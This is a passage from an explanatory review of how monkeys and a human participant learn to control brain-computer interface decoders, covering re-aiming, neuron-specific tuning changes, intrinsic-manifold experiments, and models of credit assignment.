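Jarosiewicz and colleagues tested this in three monkeys with electrodes in the arm region of the motor cortex or in the neighbouring premotor cortex, which helps plan movements. With both arms restrained, the monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a virtual cube to one of its eight corners. The experimenters first measured each unit's tuning and let the monkey use the correct decoder. For the next 200 to 400 movements or so, they rotated the directions that the decoder assigned to a random subset of units by 90°. Finally, they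 restored the original decoder to see whether any neural changes reversed, a period called the washout.

They used an average of 40 units a day. In 24 experiments they turned a quarter of the units, giving 242 misread and 734 correctly read units in total. In another 12, all with the same monkey, they turned half, giving 228 misread and 221 correctly read. Some cells may have been counted more than once, because the electrodes stayed in place from day to day.

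The researchers measured firing in the 200 milliseconds before the cursor reached the halfway point, to capture the monkey's aim before it could use vision to correct the cursor's path. They left out the first five movements to each target, when the monkey was learning fastest.

| | A quarter misread | Half misread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift in preferred direction, all units | 6.4° | 18.9° |
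| Shift expected from full re-aiming | 18.4° | 45° |
| Extra shift in the misread units | 4.6° | 5.6° |
| Extra shift expected from complete re-mapping | 90° | 90° |
| Extra shift in the misread units during washout | 0.1° | −0.4° |

The expected re-aiming figures come from the two-dimensional example, so they are only a rough guide to a three-dimensional task. They suggest the monkeys re-aimed by a third to a half of the full amount. This fits the cursor's path, which became straighter with practice but was still off course at the end.

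The extra shift in the misread units was statistically clear, but it was only 5 or 6 percent of what complete re-mapping would require. There was also some re-weighting, as the modulation depth of misread units fell by an average of 0.84 spikes a second. The depth of correctly read units fell by 0.19, which could have been chance. Units were usually included only if their depth was at least 4 or 5 spikes a second, so the misread units kept most of their influence on the cursor.

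These small changes did affect the cursor. Because the population vector is a sum, Jarosiewicz and colleagues could separate each group's contribution to the cursor's path. In the experiments with half of the units misread, the misread group pushed the cursor off course from about 125 milliseconds after the target appeared. Early in practice, the other group pushed straight towards the target until about 400 milliseconds, when the monkey seems to have seen the error and begun correcting it. Later in practice, this group pushed to the opposite side from the start of the movement, so the monkey had built the correction into its plan.

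By the end of each movement, the correctly read group's sideways contribution was the same late in practice as it had been early on, but the misread group's sideways error fell from 59 to 52 millimetres. A further change of aim should have altered both.

During the washout, the differences between the groups disappeared or became too small to detect, so any change specific to the misread neurons ended soon after the decoder that misread them was removed.

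### When do the misread neurons change more?

Chase, Kass and Schwartz (2012), in *Behavioral and neural correlates of visuomotor adaptation observed through a brain-computer interface*, tried to measure aim and tuning separately. They first assumed that the monkey aimed at each target, and fitted a tuning curve to every neuron. Then, for each target, they found the aim that made the recorded spikes of all the neurons together most probable. They refitted the tuning curves to these new aims and repeated the two steps until the fit stopped improving.

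This method can't tell a rotation of every aim in one direction from a rotation of every neuron's preferred direction in the other. Chase and colleagues assumed that the correctly read neurons had not shifted on average, so any rotation that the two groups share counts as re-aiming. They accept that the same change inside every recorded neuron would look the same as re-aiming, but they think a change in the neurons' inputs is more likely. One of their reasons is that magnetic stimulation of people's motor cortex interferes with retaining a learned correction to a movement, but not with acquiring it.

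The researchers ran 124 experiments in two monkeys, with 16 targets on a flat display and a median of 26 units. They varied how many units the decoder misread (a quarter, half or all) and by how much (30° to 90°). In most experiments the cursor was invisible until it was just over halfway to the target. The monkeys' errors at the halfway point still shrank with practice, so they were not only watching the cursor and correcting its path.

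With the aims and tuning curves in hand, Chase and colleagues could simulate what each kind of change would have done alone. In one experiment with a quarter of the units misread, the average error was:

- 25.7° with no correction
- 22.2° with only the changes in tuning
- 4.2° with only the changes in aim
- 0.7° with both

The uncorrected error is larger than 18.4° because a small random sample of neurons rarely has evenly spread preferred directions. Across all the experiments, re-aiming accounted for about 84 percent of the reduction in error and changes in tuning for about 16 percent (the paper's abstract gives 86 and 14).

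The neuron-specific correction, in which the misread units' preferred directions shifted further than the others', appeared in every condition except the two with the smallest perturbations. Chase and colleagues left out the experiments in which every unit was misread, because they had no comparison group. Both kinds of correction grew with the error, in roughly constant proportion. The largest effect of tuning came when half of the units were misread by 90°, but all ten of those experiments used the monkey that contributed only 17 of the 124 experiments, and the decoder always turned the units in the same direction, so it is hard to say that the size of the perturbation was responsible.

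Re-weighting appeared only when a quarter of the units were misread. The misread units' modulation depth then fell by 1.4 spikes a second, compared with 0.4 for the others. When half were misread, modulation depth fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the monkeys were getting tired or less thirsty. Chase and colleagues found the same pattern when they went back to the 2008 data. The balance of control moved away from the misread units in 19 of the 24 experiments with a quarter misread, but in only 6 of the 12 with half misread. One possible reason is that quieting half of the neurons would leave too few to drive the cursor well.

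The cursor's speed also suggests that the monkeys were mostly re-aiming. Complete re-mapping would restore its normal speed, while re-aiming would leave it slow. The monkeys recovered some of the lost speed within the first few movements, but they gained no more with practice, and if anything the cursor ended up slightly slower. This isn't strong evidence, because the monkeys usually had two seconds to reach the target and didn't need to go faster.

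### Could the extra shift be re-aiming too?

Re-aiming can involve more than direction. Neurons in the motor cortex also respond to posture, speed and force, and a monkey might learn to imagine different postures, speeds or forces for different targets.

Chase and colleagues give the example of a few neurons that prefer upward movements and also respond to grip force. By chance, most of these neurons could be in the misread group. If the monkey learned to imagine gripping harder for some targets than for others, it would change the firing of these neurons more than the rest and correct some of the error. The fitting method uses only direction, so this would appear as a change in the neurons' tuning.

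The other explanation is that individual neurons changed how they respond to their inputs. Chase and colleagues describe a learning rule, based on random variation in firing, that could do this using only the cursor's overall error. The monkeys' data fit both explanations. Monkeys can't report what they were imagining, and neither experiment recorded indirect neurons to see whether cells with similar tuning had changed along with the misread ones.

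### Neurons that the reward did not depend on

Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013), in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire*, used indirect neurons, which are recorded but don't determine the reward. They recorded from two monkeys' parietal reach region, an area towards the back of the brain where neurons fire according to where the monkey plans to reach. Suppose a conditioned neuron and an indirect neuron both fire more when the monkey plans to reach right, and the experimenter now rewards the conditioned neuron for firing more when the target is on the left. If the monkey solves this by planning to reach away from the target, both neurons' tuning to the target will reverse. If the reward changes only the conditioned neuron, the indirect neuron's tuning should stay the same.

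In each session the monkey first reached for one of two opposite targets after a delay. It then kept its hand still while the conditioned neuron's firing during the delay determined where a cursor appeared. The rule initially matched the neuron's natural preference, then the experimenters reversed it. Neither monkey had been trained to reach away from a target.

For each neuron, Hwang and colleagues calculated an index that is 0 if its preference for one of the two targets stayed the same and 1 if it reversed completely. In one monkey's successful trials, 74 of 124 indirect neurons scored above 0.5, meaning their preference had reversed, and the median was 0.70. In trials where the conditioned neuron failed to reverse, the median was 0.38. In the other monkey's successful trials, 22 of 32 indirect neurons reversed, with a median of 0.64.

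Some of this may come from how the trials were sorted. If two neurons normally vary together, selecting trials in which one happened to reverse will tend to select reversals in the other. This is a particular concern for the second monkey, which succeeded in only 57 percent of its last 1,000 trials, not much better than guessing. It also isn't clear why 50 of the first monkey's indirect neurons didn't reverse. Weak tuning makes the index unreliable, so noise may account for many of them, but the result is also compatible with some independence between neurons.

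Another result is harder to explain without re-aiming. After ten sessions with one pair of targets, the first monkey moved on to new pairs and new neurons. With two of the three new pairs, it got more than 80 percent right in the first session. If the reward had been gradually changing one neuron, the monkey would have had to start again with each new one.

Hwang and colleagues also changed the feedback for the monkey that was struggling. Until then, the cursor had appeared at the target after a successful trial, even though success meant planning a reach in the opposite direction. Now it appeared where the monkey had apparently planned to reach. The rule for the neuron's firing stayed the same, but the monkey reached a high, stable level within six sessions, and 27 of 31 indirect neurons reversed. The monkey had already practised the rule, so the new feedback may not fully explain the improvement.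 Still, it's easier to see why this feedback would help a monkey searching for the right aim than why it would help a neuron learning on its own.

They then gave the first monkey a harder task, in which the reward depended on the combined firing of two neurons. Planning to reach towards the targets now worked only about half the time. In one session, the monkey's firing for one target matched its natural firing for a reach planned 45° anticlockwise of that target, and its firing for the other matched a reach planned 135° anticlockwise of it. Hwang and colleagues predicted a success rate of 94 percent from the monkey's ordinary reach plans in those two directions, and the actual rate was 95 percent. Plans in random directions would have given 51 percent.

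Fetz and Baker's monkeys raised the firing of one cell while lowering that of its neighbour. They may have done this simply by finding a movement, or a plan for one, in which the first cell is naturally active and the second is not.

But in all of these tasks, the monkey could succeed by re-aiming. The results therefore show that monkeys prefer re-aiming when it works, but not what would happen if it didn't. Hwang and colleagues point out that testing this properly would require knowing everything the neurons respond to, in order to pick a pattern that no natural movement produces.

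### A participant who could report her aim

*Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019) came closer to such a test. The participant, a woman paralysed in all four limbs, had electrodes in the anterior intraparietal area, another parietal region involved in planning movements. The experimenters asked her to attempt movements only with her right wrist and to report after each trial which direction she had tried. This limited the strategies available to her and gave the experimenters a direct account of her aim.

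They began with a reversal task like Hwang and colleagues'. Until partway through the third session, she succeeded in only about 21 percent of trials, mostly because she was still trying to move towards the target. She then discovered that trying to move the other way worked, and her success rate rose to 84 percent. Of the 91 indirect neurons that had distinguished between the two targets, 80 reversed their preference. In a two-neuron task that she could also solve by re-aiming, she succeeded in 78 percent of trials. In the session of that task that the paper describes in detail, the directions she reported matched those the experimenters read from the indirect neurons.

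The important test was a two-neuron task with one target that re-aiming could not solve. A computer searched for a rule under which no direction of wrist movement would reliably produce the combination of firing needed for that target, while aiming straight at the other target still worked. Over six sessions, the participant's success rate for the solvable target was 87 percent, compared with 94 percent under the ordinary rule. Her success rate for the unsolvable target dropped from 89 percent to 50 percent. She said she had tried aiming in different directions and none seemed to help.

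So she did not learn to produce any combination of firing beyond those her wrist movements already produced. Whether she could have is less certain. She had only about an hour with each rule, because the experimenters worked out a new one each day. In the session described in detail, she got only about 50 percent when the best direction would have given her about 65, so even the best available aim seems to have been hard to find in that time. She had also been told to use her wrist, so she wasn't supposed to try imagining a foot movement, even if that would have produced the right firing.

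### Brain area, training time or task?

These studies seem to disagree. The misread neurons in the monkeys' motor cortex changed a little more than the others, while neurons in the parietal cortex seemed to change only with the subject's aim. Sakellaridi and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex may be better able to change individual neurons, or that parietal neurons may need more time to change.

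Brain area is the explanation with the least support. Re-aiming was the main correction in the motor cortex too, and a recent experiment with indirect neurons supports the same conclusion. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025) rotated the whole cursor by 30° while two monkeys controlled it in three dimensions, so re-aiming could correct the error completely. They used the unrotated trials to work out how the indirect neurons' firing related to the cursor's movement, then applied this relation to the rotated trials to see which movement the firing corresponded to.

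In the motor and premotor cortex, the indirect neurons' firing corresponded to the movement the monkeys were now aiming for rather than the one they saw. It did so even before the cursor was allowed to move. These neurons showed 59 percent of the direct neurons' correction in one monkey and 94 percent in the other. The correction also appeared in the parietal reach region, where it was weaker:

| Parietal neurons | First monkey | Second monkey |
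| --- | --- | --- |
| When the decoder used them | 13% | 64% |
| When the decoder ignored them | 14% | 37% |

In the first monkey, the parietal neurons changed by almost the same amount whether or not the decoder used them. In the second, they changed more when the decoder used them, but that comparison rests on only five sessions of each kind. Ferrea and colleagues therefore found re-aiming in both areas. They can't say whether individual neurons in either area can also change when re-aiming fails.

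The parietal experiments might also have missed a small neuron-specific change. Jarosiewicz and colleagues found an extra shift of about 5° by comparing hundreds of neurons across eight targets. The reversal tasks used only two targets, on opposite sides, and the experimenters checked whether a neuron's preference had switched from one to the other, so they would not have detected a 5° shift in the conditioned neuron.

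Whether individual neurons change also depends a good deal on the task. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a monkey that found the right aim had no error left to correct. When a decoder misreads only some of the neurons, re-aiming can straighten the cursor's path but can't stop those neurons from pushing it the wrong way. Neuron-specific learning could then reduce the remaining error by changing those neurons' tuning in the right direction.

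The feedback also differed. The monkeys in the motor cortex experiments watched the cursor move for at least part of each trial, so a slightly better pattern of firing produced a visibly better path. Sakellaridi and colleagues' participant saw only where the cursor ended up and whether she had succeeded, so she would have had few ways of noticing if her neurons had moved a little towards the required combination. Fetz and Finocchio's monkey, which quickly learned to fire a cell with its muscles silent, could see partial success on a meter.

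Training time is the best explanation for the participant's failure in the unsolvable task. Within a single session, the misread neurons in the monkeys' motor cortex changed only about a twentieth as much as complete re-mapping would have required. If her parietal neurons had learned at the same rate, she would still have failed. Chase and colleagues suspect that monkeys re-aim within tens of trials, while changes in individual neurons take thousands. They cite an experiment by Ganguly and Carmena (2009) in which monkeys used the same scrambled decoder every day. The monkeys recovered their skill in about a week, and by then the neurons' tuning to the targets had been completely rearranged. Ganguly and Carmena didn't separate aim from tuning, but a simple change of aim seems unlikely to have been enough with a scrambled decoder.

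None of these studies tested parietal neurons under the same conditions. Hwang and colleagues followed one conditioned neuron for nine sessions, but the monkey could satisfy their rule by re-aiming. To find out whether parietal neurons are less flexible than motor cortex neurons, an experimenter would have to train the same neurons for weeks on a single rule that re-aiming can't satisfy, give feedback on partial success, and run the identical task in the motor cortex.

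## Which activity patterns can reward produce, and how fast?

Sakellaridi and colleagues' participant didn't learn the combination of firing that re-aiming couldn't produce, but it is hard to tell why because her decoder used only two neurons. Experiments with dozens of neurons give clearer evidence. The experimenters first identify which patterns the neurons normally produce together, then reward a monkey for producing patterns inside or outside that set.

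### The intrinsic manifold

Take three neurons, A, B and C, and note at each moment how far each one's firing rate is above or below its average. The three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. If the neurons fired independently, the points would spread out in every direction. But suppose that C gets its input from A and B, so that its rate changes by roughly the sum of theirs:

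change in C ≈ change in A + change in B

The points now lie near a plane. The patterns (+6, 0, +6) and (0, +6, +6) are on it, but (+6, +6, 0) is not. Each neuron's activity in that last pattern is common on its own, since A and B often rise by 6 and C is often at its average, but this population doesn't normally produce the combination.

The plane is the population's intrinsic manifold, the low-dimensional set of activity patterns that a recorded population normally produces. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used the idea to predict what monkeys could learn. They recorded 85 to 91 units in the motor cortex, so their space had that many dimensions, and they found the manifold with a statistical method called factor analysis. It describes each unit's activity like this:

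activity = loadings × factors + private noise

The factors are a few signals that the units share. A unit's loadings are fixed numbers for how strongly it follows each factor, and its private noise is variation that it shares with no other unit. The three-neuron example has two factors. Neuron A follows one, B follows the other, and C follows both. The manifold contains every pattern that the factors could produce without the private noise.

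Sadtler and colleagues estimated a new ten-factor manifold every day from 80 calibration trials, which gave them about 1,400 snapshots of activity, each lasting 45 milliseconds. Afterwards they fitted models with between 2 and 30 factors to three quarters of each day's data and tested them on the rest. The best number of factors averaged about ten but ranged from 4 to 16. On 78 of the 88 days, ten factors did nearly as well as the best number. Ten was therefore a reasonable choice, but the researchers don't claim it is the "true" dimensionality of the motor cortex, which probably depends on what the animal is doing.

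### Decoders inside and outside the manifold

Suppose the three neurons move a cursor along a line, and the decoder sets its velocity to A + C. The experimenter can replace this with B + C or with A + B:

| Pattern (A, B, C) | On the plane? | Original decoder: A + C | New decoder: B + C | New decoder: A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+6, 0, +6) | Yes | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, +6, +6) | Yes | 6 | 12 | 6 |
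| (+6, +6, 0) | No | 6 | 6 | 12 |

With the original decoder, the monkey can move the cursor fast by producing the first pattern. Changing the decoder to B + C is a within-manifold change. The first pattern then moves the cursor only half as fast, but the monkey can restore the speed by switching to the second pattern, which it already produces at other times.

The change to A + B is an outside-manifold change. To get a velocity of 12 without more activity overall, the monkey needs the third pattern, which breaks the usual relation between the neurons. The best pattern of the same overall size on the plane gives a velocity of only about 6.9, so the monkey can still move the cursor with its old patterns, but more slowly.

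In the real experiment, the decoder first combined the units' activity into ten factors, then converted the factors into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. For a within-manifold change, Sadtler and colleagues shuffled the factors between the two steps, which they could do in 3,628,800 ways. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before the first step, so that the decoder combined them in ways that didn't match how they normally fire together. In the three-neuron example, the within-manifold change swaps the two factors, which turns A + C into B + C, and the outside-manifold change swaps neurons B and C, which turns A + C into A + B.

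### One or two hours of practice

Two male rhesus monkeys moved the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They got juice if they reached the target within 7.5 seconds. With the original decoder they succeeded almost every time, in about a second. The experimenters then switched to a new decoder, for 600 trials with monkey J and 400 with monkey L, before returning to the original for 200 washout trials.

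The experimenters used each monkey's activity with the original decoder to calculate how the cursor would move with a new one if the monkey learned nothing. They kept decoders that would disrupt the monkey's control without removing it entirely.

To score each session, they combined success rate and speed and calculated what fraction of the lost performance the monkey recovered. A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery. If speed alone counted, and the time to reach a target rose from 1 second to 3 and then fell to 1.5, the score would be 0.75. They used the best block of 50 trials in each session, which tends to make any session look somewhat better than it was. The difference between the two kinds of change is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

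That difference was clear in both monkeys. They regained good control after within-manifold changes (28 sessions with J and 14 with L) but kept performing poorly after outside-manifold changes (39 and 15 sessions). In the washout, J was briefly worse with the original decoder after a within-manifold session, as expected if he had to undo something he had learned. There was less sign of this after outside-manifold sessions. L's results went in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

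Sadtler and colleagues left out sessions in which a monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. Nine of the 11 sessions they left out for monkey J used outside-manifold decoders. If he stopped because he couldn't control the cursor, the published comparison understates how hard those decoders were to use.

The researchers also checked other explanations for the difference in learning. On average, the two kinds of decoder initially disrupted performance by similar amounts and differed from the original decoder by similar angles. The monkeys' hands barely moved with either. In J's sessions, the outside-manifold decoders could differ from the original along more dimensions, which might have made the solution harder to find. In L's sessions, the researchers shuffled the units in ten groups, which gave both kinds of decoder the same number of possible changes, and the difference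 in learning remained.

For every new decoder, the researchers also calculated the smallest change in firing that would restore the cursor's movement, and how far this would shift each unit's preferred direction. The shifts were about equally large for both kinds of decoder. So the outside-manifold decoders were harder because of the combinations of changes they required, not because individual neurons had to change their tuning more.

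This is compatible with Fetz's monkeys learning to fire single neurons. A decoder that uses one neuron can reward any pattern in which that neuron is active, and the monkey can usually produce such a pattern already.

### Old patterns for new goals

The manifold contains many patterns that a monkey could in principle produce but hadn't produced during the experiment, such as stronger versions of familiar ones. In a follow-up published in 2018, the same group analysed 48 experiments with J, L and a third monkey to see whether monkeys use these patterns when they learn a within-manifold decoder. The monkeys mostly did not, which the Simons Foundation describes as recycling in *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018).

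The group compared three hypotheses. Suppose one factor now moves the cursor half as far as before, and another moves it twice as far. Under *realignment*, the monkey extends the range of the second factor, because activity there has become more useful. Under *rescaling*, it uses the first factor more and the second less, so that each moves the cursor as far as it used to. Under *reassociation*, it keeps both ranges the same and uses its existing activity patterns for different targets.

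To predict the activity under each hypothesis, a computer searched for the patterns that would give the best cursor control. All the patterns had to stay on the manifold, with firing rates the units could reach and realistic variability. For reassociation, the search was limited to patterns the monkey had produced before the decoder changed, and for rescaling, it was limited to a rescaled version of those patterns.

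The researchers then compared the last 50 trials before the change with the 50 best trials after it. For each later pattern, they measured the distance in ten dimensions to the most similar earlier patterns. If the monkey had begun to produce new patterns, these distances would be large.

| | Overall set of patterns | Time to reach the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted by realignment | Expands | Much shorter than the monkeys achieved |
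| Predicted by rescaling | Expands | Slightly shorter |
| Predicted by reassociation | Stays about the same | About the same |
| Recorded from the monkeys | Stayed about the same | Still longer than with the original decoder |

Reassociation fitted the data best. It also explains why the monkeys didn't fully recover, because a fixed set of patterns may lack ones that drive the new decoder strongly in some directions.

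A weaker form of realignment was harder to rule out. The group calculated that the monkeys would perform as well as they did if the patterns moved only about 15 percent of the way towards the best possible ones. A change that small would hardly show in the overall set of patterns. But it would also leave the patterns for each direction of movement close to what they had been, and the researchers found that the monkeys now used many patterns for a given direction that had previously belonged to other directions. There was still a hint of realignment, since the monkeys tended to learn slightly more in experiments where activity came to vary more along the dimensions that the new decoder used.

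Perhaps the monkeys could have produced new patterns but had too little reason to. They got the same drop of water whenever the cursor arrived within 7.5 seconds, although a faster cursor brought the next trial sooner. In *Set in one's thoughts*, a commentary on the follow-up, Galgali and Mante accept that nobody can completely exclude this explanation. They doubt it, because the monkeys seem to have chosen the most accurate solution that their existing patterns allowed, which doesn't look like a lack of effort. The group also found no larger changes in the experiments where new patterns would have helped more. Both arguments are reasonable, but a more direct test would be to reward the monkey only when the cursor arrives sooner than the old patterns could bring it.

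The limit may exist because reassociation needs less rewiring than realignment. Galgali and Mante explain that the brain could reassociate by changing the input that the motor cortex receives for each target, while realignment would probably require changes to the connections among motor cortex neurons. Aaron Batista, a senior researcher in the group, similarly suggested in Nautilus' *Brains Cling to Old Habits When Learning New Tricks* that those connections may be too hard to change quickly, and that the brain may be "reluctant to let go of things it already knows how to do."

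### Tuning can change while the patterns stay the same

Reassociation can change a neuron's tuning completely. Suppose that before the decoder changes, the monkey uses the pattern (+6, 0, +6) for the right target and (0, +6, +6) for the upper one, with the opposite patterns for left and down. After learning, it uses the second pattern for right and the first for up, and the patterns for left and down are swapped too.

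| Neuron | Change in rate before (right, up, left, down) | Change in rate after | Preferred direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +6, 0, −6, 0 | 0, +6, 0, −6 | 0° becomes 90° |
| B | 0, +6, 0, −6 | +6, 0, −6, 0 | 90° becomes 0° |
| C | +6, +6, −6, −6 | +6, +6, −6, −6 | Stays at 45° |

The monkey still produces the same four patterns as before, and A still fires with C and independently of B, but the target that goes with each pattern has changed. An experimenter who recorded only A would therefore report that its preferred direction had turned by 90°. If the input to the motor cortex is what changed, A may also respond to that input as it always did.

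Re-aiming is the simplest case of this, because all the neurons seem to shift by the same angle. In the example, the neurons shift by different amounts and in different directions, so unequal shifts aren't enough to show that individual neurons have changed. Jarosiewicz and colleagues chose the misread neurons at random, so a reassociation might shift one neuron more than another, but it shouldn't consistently shift the misread group more than the rest.

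The 2018 follow-up probably doesn't contradict the small extra shift found in the misread neurons. It looked only at the ten shared factors, and a shift of about 5° in some of the neurons could be too small to show there. Galgali and Mante say it isn't immediately clear how the population results relate to the changes that other researchers have found in single units.

Activity can also change for reasons other than learning. Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021), in *Learning is shaped by abrupt changes in neural engagement*, found that a short pause in the task or a switch to a new decoder abruptly changed activity in the monkeys' motor cortex, along the dimensions in which activity normally varies most. From trial to trial, activity along these dimensions rose and fell with pupil size, a common sign of arousal. So if an experimenter measures tuning just before and just after switching decoders,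 some of the difference may come from a change in how alert or engaged the animal is.

### Days and weeks of practice

Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that monkeys might learn outside-manifold decoders with several days of practice, and in 2019 members of the same group reported that they could. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*, new activity patterns emerged over this longer period, and the researchers causally linked them to the monkeys' improved control. They could do this because the decoder determines how each pattern moves the cursor.

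The monkeys were trained on the difficult task incrementally, and a computer model suggests why this could help. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* describes a simulated network that has to learn how errors in the cursor's movement should change its own activity. The network can't learn this relation when a new decoder lies too far outside the manifold. The proposed solution is to insert three intermediate decoders, each of which overlaps with the patterns the network produces at that stage.

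The three-neuron example illustrates the effect of an intermediate decoder. With A + B, patterns on the plane can reach at most 58 percent of the velocity that the best pattern of the same size would give. With A + ½B + ½C, which is halfway between the original decoder and A + B, they can reach up to 88 percent. The monkey would start with fairly good control, and small departures from the plane would make the cursor noticeably faster. If the monkey's usual patterns shifted in that direction, the next decoder would require a smaller change.

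In another 2019 experiment, researchers followed neurons in two macaques for several weeks while the monkeys practised with unfamiliar decoders. They designed the decoders to distinguish changes common to all the neurons from changes in individual ones. The common changes appeared in the first minutes to hours and quickly reduced cursor errors. Changes in individual neurons built up over the following weeks.

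This supports Chase and colleagues' suspicion that individual neurons change far more slowly than a monkey's aim. The small neuron-specific shifts in single-session experiments could therefore be the start of a process that takes much longer than one session.

The individual neurons kept changing long after the errors had stopped shrinking, and these later changes accompanied more efficient control of the cursor. Complete re-mapping would have this kind of effect, because it restores the speed that re-aiming can't restore. An experimenter who stopped measuring tuning once the animal's accuracy had levelled off would therefore miss much of the change.

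### How new are the new patterns?

A manifold depends on the behaviour used to estimate it. Sadtler and colleagues estimated theirs from 80 trials a day of one task, in which a monkey with restrained arms moved a cursor towards eight targets or watched it move towards them. The same monkey will produce other patterns when it climbs, scratches or peels a banana. A manifold estimated only from Georgopoulos and colleagues' reaching task would have missed the cells that were silent during that task.

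"Outside the manifold" therefore means outside the patterns in the calibration data, and the monkey's brain may have produced such patterns at other times. When monkeys learn to produce them after several days, they may have created them by changing connections in the motor cortex. Or they may have found, after a long search, that an activity pattern from some unrelated movement works in the task. This would be a form of re-aiming and would leave the neurons' relation to that movement intact. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters would need to record the same neurons during a wide range of natural behaviour before training.

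The samples are also small. The 2014 study used two monkeys, and the 2018 follow-up analysed data from the same two plus one more, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The recordings covered about 90 units, each of which may have combined several cells, out of the many millions of neurons in the motor cortex. A fixed set of patterns among these units doesn't rule out changes in unrecorded neurons.

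### The order of the patterns

So far, a pattern has meant the neurons' activity at one moment. But moving a cursor takes a sequence of patterns, and the connections between neurons may limit the order in which patterns can occur.

Activity in a monkey's motor cortex normally passes through its patterns in a characteristic order. In 2025 the Pittsburgh group reported a direct test of whether monkeys using a BCI could break that order. One task was to produce the natural sequence backwards. The monkeys couldn't do it, even though the reversed sequence contains no unfamiliar patterns. Weeks of practice might give a different result, as they did for outside-manifold decoders.

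Limits on order could also explain why some within-manifold decoders are harder than others. A 2026 modelling study examined this in simulated networks that move a cursor to eight targets while receiving feedback about its position. After initial training, the modellers changed the decoder and let the networks adjust only their inputs, not the connections between their neurons.

The networks behaved much like the monkeys. After 200 trials of retraining, they had typically recovered 90 percent of their lost performance with within-manifold decoders and 40 percent with outside-manifold ones. Their activity patterns kept nearly the same overall structure. When the modellers let the connections between the neurons change instead, that structure changed too. This result supports the idea that the monkeys' fast learning came from new inputs to the motor cortex, but it comes from simulated networks,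 and the modellers present it as a prediction for experimenters to test.

The networks learned some of the 170 within-manifold decoders much faster than others, and a given decoder was about equally hard each time a network trained on it. The modellers trace much of this variation to *controllability*, or how easily the inputs can steer the network's activity in the directions the decoder uses. Activity may vary a lot in some direction during the original task, yet the inputs may have little power to push it that way to move the cursor. A decoder's position relative to the manifold therefore only partly predicts how quickly an animal will learn it.

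The model doesn't explain how an animal finds the right inputs. The networks learned by gradient descent, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts the connection accordingly. A monkey's only feedback is seeing where the cursor went and sometimes getting a drop of water.

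## How does a reward reach the neuron that earned it?

Gradient descent uses the decoder's weights, which an animal cannot access. A reward such as a drop of water doesn't indicate which of millions of active neurons moved the cursor, or in which direction.

The reward also comes late. In a recent experiment with mice, the equipment alone added a delay of about half a second between the conditioned neuron's activity and the device's movement, and many other neurons fired in that time. So credit assignment also involves working out which moment of activity earned the reward.

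Researchers have proposed two main answers. In the first, a general form of re-aiming, the brain searches over a small number of commands to the motor cortex and leaves the connections inside the motor cortex alone. In the second, synapses on or near the rewarded neuron change. The difference matters for the neuron's tuning because a neuron whose synapses have changed responds differently to its inputs, which could affect its firing in other tasks too.

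### Searching over a few commands

Menéndez, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, start from the number of synapses the brain would have to adjust. The motor cortex contains trillions. Without knowing the decoder's weights, the brain could find out whether strengthening a given synapse helps only by trial and error, which becomes very slow when many things can vary. But a movement command may need only a few numbers, such as a direction and a speed.

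If each number in the command has eight possible settings, two numbers give 64 combinations and fifteen give about 35 trillion. A sensible learner wouldn't try them all, but better search methods also slow down as the number of variables grows.

Menéndez (2021), in *A Theory of Sensorimotor Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control*, his doctoral thesis, had already set out the same model. A command θ is a short list of numbers. It drives a group of upstream neurons, which drive the motor cortex, which moves the cursor:

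| Stage | Equation | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream neurons | u = φ(Uθ) | Each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the command's numbers |
| Motor cortex | τ dx/dt = −x + W_rec r + W_in u | Each neuron's internal level x moves towards the total input from other motor cortex neurons (W_rec r) and from upstream (W_in u) |
| Firing rates | r = φ(x) | The rate equals the internal level |
| Cursor | y = Dr + c | The decoder D adds up the weighted rates, plus a constant |

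The function φ replaces any negative number with zero, because a neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes. The constant τ sets how quickly the motor cortex responds.

For each target, the best command is the one that minimises this quantity:

(distance between y and the required output)² + γ × cost of the upstream activity

The penalty, weighted by γ, grows with the square of the upstream firing rates. Without it, the model could reach any target it had a pattern for by driving the neurons implausibly hard. Menéndez and colleagues simulated 256 randomly connected motor cortex neurons and read the cursor's output after one second. Learning changes only θ, while the connections U, W_rec and W_in stay fixed, and no part of the model adjusts an individual neuron.

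Even so, a search over commands can satisfy a rule about individual neurons. Take three neurons, with invented firing rates under four commands:

| Command | A | B | C | A − B | A − C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Up | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 7 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| Down | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The animal should use the command for right if the experimenter rewards A for firing more than B, and the command for left if the experimenter rewards B for firing more than A. Fetz and Baker's monkeys could have separated the activity of neighbouring cells in this way. But A and C rise and fall together, so none of these commands makes their firing rates differ by more than one spike a second.

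Menéndez and colleagues tried this with 500 random pairs of simulated neurons and found a suitable command for most pairs in at least one direction, and for many pairs in both. Strongly correlated pairs were the hardest to separate. Similarly, Clancy and colleagues found in 2014 that mice tended to do worse the more strongly the conditioned neurons' activity was correlated beforehand. However, some indirect neurons in those mice were active early in learning and silent by the end, which the model with two command variables doesn't reproduce.

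### One model for several results

The same model can explain why decoders outside the intrinsic manifold are harder to learn than those inside it. With two command variables, the simulated motor cortex could reach most targets with the within-manifold decoders but fell well short with the outside-manifold ones. With 15 to 20 variables, it did about as well with the outside-manifold decoders as it had with the within-manifold ones. The monkeys may therefore have learned the outside-manifold decoders slowly because they had to search longer for useful commands, rather than because rewiring the motor cortex takes time.

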